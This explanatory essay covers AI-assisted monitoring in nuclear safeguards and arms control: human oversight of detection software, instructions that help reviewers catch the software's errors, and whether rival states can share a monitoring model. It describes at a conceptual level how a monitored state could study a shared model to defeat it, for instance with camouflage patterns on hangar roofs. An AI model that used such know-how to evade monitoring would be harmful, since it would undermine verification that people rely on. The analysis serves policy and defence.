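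These figures suggest how much a team might gain. Suppose a person also spots two-thirds of the spliced images, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The share that at least one of them catches is then

1 − (0.53 × 0.33) ≈ 0.82.

That would be a large improvement on 47%. But if the person also wrongly suspected a third of genuine images, they would raise about 233 false alarms for every 700 genuine images. The mistakes may also be related, since Sandia's participants overlooked Ts that people without an aid usually found.

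Cassani and colleagues argue that people and AI can detect forgeries better together than separately. The accuracy figures above don't test that claim, because they come from people and software working separately. All the researchers worked for Aptima, an American contractor that develops the kind of human-machine systems they recommend, so independent tests would be valuable.

The company also tried early versions of its tools with users in defence, law enforcement and journalism. Users often did not know which tool suited which image, so they ran all of them. When the tools disagreed, a combined score confused users. They preferred to see each result separately, with an explanation, and trusted the system more when it showed them the disagreement. Showing results separately would be useful in nuclear monitoring, where a conflict between a camera and a radiation detector may be the only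 sign of deception, and averaging their results could hide it.

### What helped people catch more errors

Sandia's last two experiments tested whether better instructions would help. All participants read that the aid could be wrong, and each group then received a different final instruction. The table averages the published results for the aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate.

| Final instruction | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
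|---|---|---|
| Judge all images correctly | 43% | 26% |
| Images with a T matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a T matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Watch for any error by the aid | 59% | 37% |
| Watch for false alarms in particular | 47% | 29% |
| Watch for misses in particular | 43% | 31% |

The best instruction for finding missed Ts was, oddly, to concentrate on the images without a T. People then spent more time on images that had no box, which is where the missed Ts were, and caught 42% of the misses, compared with 26% in the group that received only the general reminder. If reviewers improved as much against an attacker who had hidden all 100 casks, the number they missed would fall from 74 to 58.

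A general warning to watch for the aid's errors also worked better than the simple reminder. A warning specifically about misses did not clearly improve results, even though misses were the errors people needed to find. An inspectorate might therefore do better to make checking the rejected clips a reviewer's main job than to remind everyone that the software sometimes misses things.

Stronger warnings may have more effect. Matzen and colleagues cite research by Kunar and Watson on software that marks possible cancers in breast scans. Warning people that relying on the marks might make them miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use the marks at all improved their performance on scans where the marks were wrong. However, people who ignore the marks lose the benefit of the correct ones. Reviewers who search first and look at the marks afterwards would keep that benefit, though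 this would take longer.

Another option is to make the software more sensitive. Gastelum and colleagues recommend that developers of safeguards tools accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, because people are better at correcting false alarms than misses. Frequent false alarms might also keep reviewers alert. In the third experiment, people caught 26% of the 90% aid's misses when false alarms made up one-third of its errors, and 44% when they made up two-thirds, though the difference could be due to chance. Test clips with known answers might have a similar effect without making the software worse.

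People will tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Matzen and colleagues cite experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing another task. Frequent false alarms slowed them down and made them worse at responding to real alarms.

Making the work faster can also make errors harder to notice. In earlier Sandia research on a different inspection task, participants comparing two lists were more likely to overlook subtle errors when the layout let them compare quickly. An inspectorate that judges a new tool mainly by the hours it saves could choose one that makes inspectors more likely to miss such errors.

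People like AI systems to explain their outputs, but the evidence that explanations help them catch errors is weak. Users in Aptima's trials wanted explanations more than accuracy or speed, and found coloured highlights on an image useful only when clear written explanations came with them. These were preferences, and people can like an explanation without getting better at spotting mistakes. Matzen and colleagues cite studies in which users ignored information about how a model worked, or trusted the model too much, sometimes over their own judgement.

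A log of response times could help an inspectorate identify reviewers who accept alerts without checking them. In Sandia's third experiment, people who accepted a false alarm answered faster than people who recognized it as false. But people who overlooked a T had generally searched for about as long as those who found it, so the log would not reveal a reviewer who searched carefully and still failed to see the cask.

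## Can rival states share a monitoring system without revealing how to deceive it?

The reviewers in the previous section work for the state that runs the software, but in a treaty between rivals, the monitored state also has to accept the result. Suppose country A's software counts 24 nuclear bombers at an airbase where country B has declared 20. B denies it and asks to examine the model. A can refuse, but then B can claim that the software is wrong or that A rigged it. If A shares the model, B can use its weights to work out how to make it undercount next time.

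### Why proof and secrecy conflict

Arms control negotiators faced versions of this problem long before AI. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, describes the problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring that shows whether a state is complying can also give a rival information it could use in a war. Vaynman examines how AI and advanced satellites may change this trade-off, and finds that most research on new verification technology considers only the gains in transparency.

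An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes an early example from 1962, when a secret committee of American officials discussed arms control in space. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would expose the country's first spy satellites, which belonged to an agency whose existence stayed secret until 1992.

Even one published result can reveal what a monitoring system can do. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret satellite picture of a failed Iranian missile launch. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that outside analysts used the picture's angle and shadows to identify the satellite that probably took it, and learned that such satellites had a resolution of 10 centimetres or better.

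Withholding information can also create suspicion. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let the host country cover a missile's warheads while inspectors counted the bumps. Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers on American Trident II missiles because they suspected a missile might carry more than eight warheads.

Mark Daley argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that these problems make each other worse. Providing more assurance exposes more secrets, but limiting exposure leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of a treaty use to demand more assurance. He also argued that better AI analysis detects more violations but lets a rival infer more from the same data. He was writing about treaties that would limit AI itself, but this point applies directly to monitoring. For example, software that counts bombers for a treaty might also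 reveal from the same pictures how many are fit to fly.

Sharing a model is also more dangerous than sharing a camera, because a state with a copy of the model can test its camouflage on it in advance. A state that knows a satellite's resolution still has to hide a missile from it without that practice.

### What earlier treaties allowed

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to monitor each other without sharing equipment or explaining how their satellites worked. Each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. The US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting missiles and bombers, but Morić and Korda write that both countries observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence.

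These rules are hard to apply to AI. Hanging a tarpaulin over a missile to hide it from satellites is plainly deliberate concealment. But suppose B paints its hangar roofs in a pattern that makes A's software overlook the bombers parked beside them. People can still see the bombers, so B can say that the paint is decoration and conceals nothing. To prove otherwise, A would have to show how the pattern affects its model, which would help B design a more effective pattern. A new treaty could avoid this argument by banning unusual markings near treaty-limited weapons, whatever the markings are for.

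Some treaties also let inspectors bring equipment that both sides had approved. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. New START also allowed pre-approved radiation detectors, so that inspectors could confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as the host claimed.

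A host can take a neutron detector apart without learning much that would help it cheat, because the warheads still give off neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz stress that trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI systems have nothing comparable. They are discussing how to verify military AI, but the contrast also matters when AI is used for verification. Both sides can test the detector with a source of known strength and expect it to respond the same way in the field, but test results don't assure them that a classifier will behave in the field as it did in testing.

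On-site inspection was the usual way to settle doubts. New START allowed 18 inspections a year. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes two types. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors counted the missiles or bombers and checked the number of warheads on one of them. Type Two inspections covered sites that had only non-deployed systems.

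Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems of this kind, which detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail, including the IAEA's earlier safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, such as Iraq's. A record of known failures leaves out undetected deception, so it probably makes every system look somewhat better than it is. Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, which suggests that rivals might first try AI where a mistake would matter less.

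### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections had already stopped by the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded to the suspension with countermeasures.

Talks on a successor have been slow to start. Russia offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. But in August 2026, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China, and that there was no dialogue. No nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remains in force (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In October, according to VietNamNet's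 *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China.

The three leaders agreed there in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their agreement doesn't restore limits or inspections.

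The United States and Russia still have their satellites and other intelligence. In November 2025, Morić and Korda wrote that the two countries were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But their promises under New START not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them lapsed with the treaty. IAEA safeguards continue because they rest on other agreements.

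Satellites and intelligence can reveal a lot without inspectors. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. That conclusion does not rule out small violations.

### Satellites and AI in place of inspectors

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose to build on this by keeping New START's limits and verifying them by satellite, with each country helping the other make its observations. They call this "cooperative technical means". The country under inspection would open a missile silo when a satellite passed over, or uncover a missile's warheads so that the other side could count them.

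AI would do much of the routine searching. Radar satellites would image a bomber base in any weather, and an algorithm would find, classify and count the aircraft. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read a code painted on each bomber, and inspectors would compare the codes with the host country's declaration. At warhead stores, software would compare radar images from successive passes for signs of traffic. The host might lay metal chains across the access roads so that any lorry driving over them would cause a visible change in the images.

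The painted codes would also make the software easier to share. If the two sides disagree about a bomber, they can both read the number in the picture without examining the model.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a state could cheat between passes. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. Six satellite passes a day would average one every four hours, but if five came in the morning and one in the evening, the overnight gap might still be long enough to load a missile unseen. The longest gap between passes therefore has to be shorter than 12 hours.

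Remote checks could make up in number for some of what they lack in quality. Suppose 5% of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared. Even if all 18 yearly inspections had been Type One, each checking one randomly chosen missile, the chance of including at least one violation would have been

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%.

Now suppose satellites check 60 missiles a year but recognise only 70% of the violations they see. The chance of catching at least one is

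1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)⁶⁰ ≈ 88%.

Repeated checks help only if the failures are random. If the host has a cover that hides the extra warheads every time, 60 checks are no better than one.

Morić and Korda accept that their plan would miss some small-scale cheating. A host country could put an inflatable object or a cover in a silo to make it look loaded or empty. Satellites also can't tell a real warhead from a dummy, but a treaty sets a maximum number of warheads, so a country that displays dummies as real ones only uses up its own allowance.

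A more serious objection is that a system for counting weapons can help an enemy destroy them. Shanahan's warning about AI that finds submarines and mobile launchers applies here, although analysts disagree about how decisively AI changes such searches, as *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, notes. Morić and Korda propose letting a country remove or hide the simpler markings on its mobile launchers when they go on patrol. That protects the launchers, but it also stops the system from counting them when they are hardest to find.

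### Four ways to share a monitoring system

Rival states could share the model, the data, both or neither. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the monitored state learns | Who can dispute a result |
|---|---|---|
| One open model | The weights, the training data and every score | Either side, by running the model again |
| One model held by a neutral body | The results and whatever the body publishes about its tests | Either side, by asking the body for a review |
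| Separate national models, shared authenticated data | The images, but not the other side's model | Either side, by pointing to the shared image |
| AI only chooses where people inspect | Which sites the other side selects | Either side can dispute what the inspectors find, but not the choice of site |

An open model makes disputes about the software easiest to settle, because anyone can repeat the calculation. It also gives a deceiver the most help. As with printed patterns, that help is probably less useful against a satellite than against a camera inside a plant.

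If a neutral body held the model, neither side would see its weights. The body could publish a digital fingerprint of the model, so that both sides would know if anyone replaced it. But they would still have to agree on who trains it and with what data. The Union of Concerned Scientists profile *Sara Al-Sayed* describes a researcher who is studying how biased training data might affect the way AI interprets images of strategic weapons. If most of the training pictures came from American bases, for example, Russia could reasonably ask whether the model was as accurate on Russian ones. A leak of the weights would be worse than open publication, because only one side might know about it.

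Having each state run its own model is closest to what the superpowers did in the Cold War. If state A's software finds a picture showing 24 bombers, A can show the picture to state B. B's own model may count 20, but people on both sides can count the bombers themselves. Morić and Korda make the related point that a state can publish commercial satellite images to expose a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. This approach fails when people can't see the evidence for themselves. If A bases its accusation on a score that combines thousands of faint radar changes, B has no reason to accept it, and A has to reveal its method or drop the accusation.

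If AI only chooses where people inspect, nobody has to defend its output. Suppose a country has 100 sites, one of which is cheating, and the other side may inspect 18 a year. It lets its model choose 12 and draws 6 at random. If an undeceived model would always include the guilty site in its 12, and *p* is the probability that B has fooled it, the chance of inspecting that site within a year is

(1 − *p*) + 0.06*p*.

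Drawing all 18 at random would give 18%, so the model helps unless *p* is above about 0.87. The 6 random visits, like random checks in safeguards, are there in case B has succeeded. They also make it harder for B to learn about the model from the sites the model selects, as long as B isn't told which visits are random.

The most realistic start for the United States and Russia seems to be for each to run its own model on shared images. Neither country would have to hand over its software, and Russia would not have to admit inspectors. Using AI to choose inspection sites would give stronger evidence, but both countries would first have to allow inspections again.

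### Does AI favour the hider or the seeker?

All four arrangements could become outdated if concealment improves faster than detection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others find out. They expect AI to make concealment easier by replacing scarce experts, and 3D printing to do so by reducing the need for large, conspicuous factories.

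They give each side a score on an invented scale, 20 for the hider and 50 for the seeker at the start, and define the hider's advantage as

*A* = hider's score − seeker's score.

The chance of detecting a secret programme is then

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4*A*)).

The chance is 98% when the seeker is 10 points ahead, 55% when the scores are equal, and 12% when the hider is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10%, because defectors, leaks or luck might always expose a programme.

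The hider's score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a maximum of 120, at one of three speeds. The seeker's score rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a better-funded version, the seeker gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and the model is also more sensitive to the gap between the scores. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt to build a secret weapon every 20 years on average. In another version, that rate can quadruple once the hider is far ahead, because more states are tempted to try. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

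| Initial doubling time of the hider's score | Ordinary detection | Better-funded detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Better-funded detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that investing in detection works well when the hider makes slow or moderate progress. If the hider progresses very fast, they would put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

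The model is meant to organise thinking, not to forecast, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The hider's score can reach 120, while even the better-funded seeker's stops at 82, so the hider always wins eventually. In the model's slowest case, the hider pulls ahead after about 10.3 years, so the reassuring 0.3% figure comes from stopping the calculation at ten years.

One of their sensitivity results also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. But in their equation, the expected number of undetected attempts is proportional to one minus that minimum, so that number would fall by only about 6%.

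The assumption that detection improves in occasional steps has some historical support. For instance, the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. But AI could improve detection continuously, as developers retrain the software that searches satellite images. The model doesn't include continuous improvement, so it can't show which side AI favours.

The evidence from actual searches is mixed. In 2021, independent researchers found 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. If the Chinese silos are similar in size, builders had to move about 350,000 cubic metres, and no software trick can remove that much earth. Korda's team had also followed clues in Chinese state media for years, so people deserve part of the credit for the discovery.

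Mobile launchers are much harder to find. New START gave the host an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw Russia use that time to move launchers out. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour. AI can search that area far faster than people can, but the launcher's crew only need to fool it until the search ends. The final assembly of a weapon is even harder to detect because, as Allison and Herzog note, it can take place in a small laboratory.

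AI therefore probably gives the most help to states looking for large, fixed objects that take months to build, and to states hiding small objects that move or fit indoors. Rivals that want to try shared monitoring could start with silos and with bombers at their bases, where both sides can most easily see a model's mistakes.
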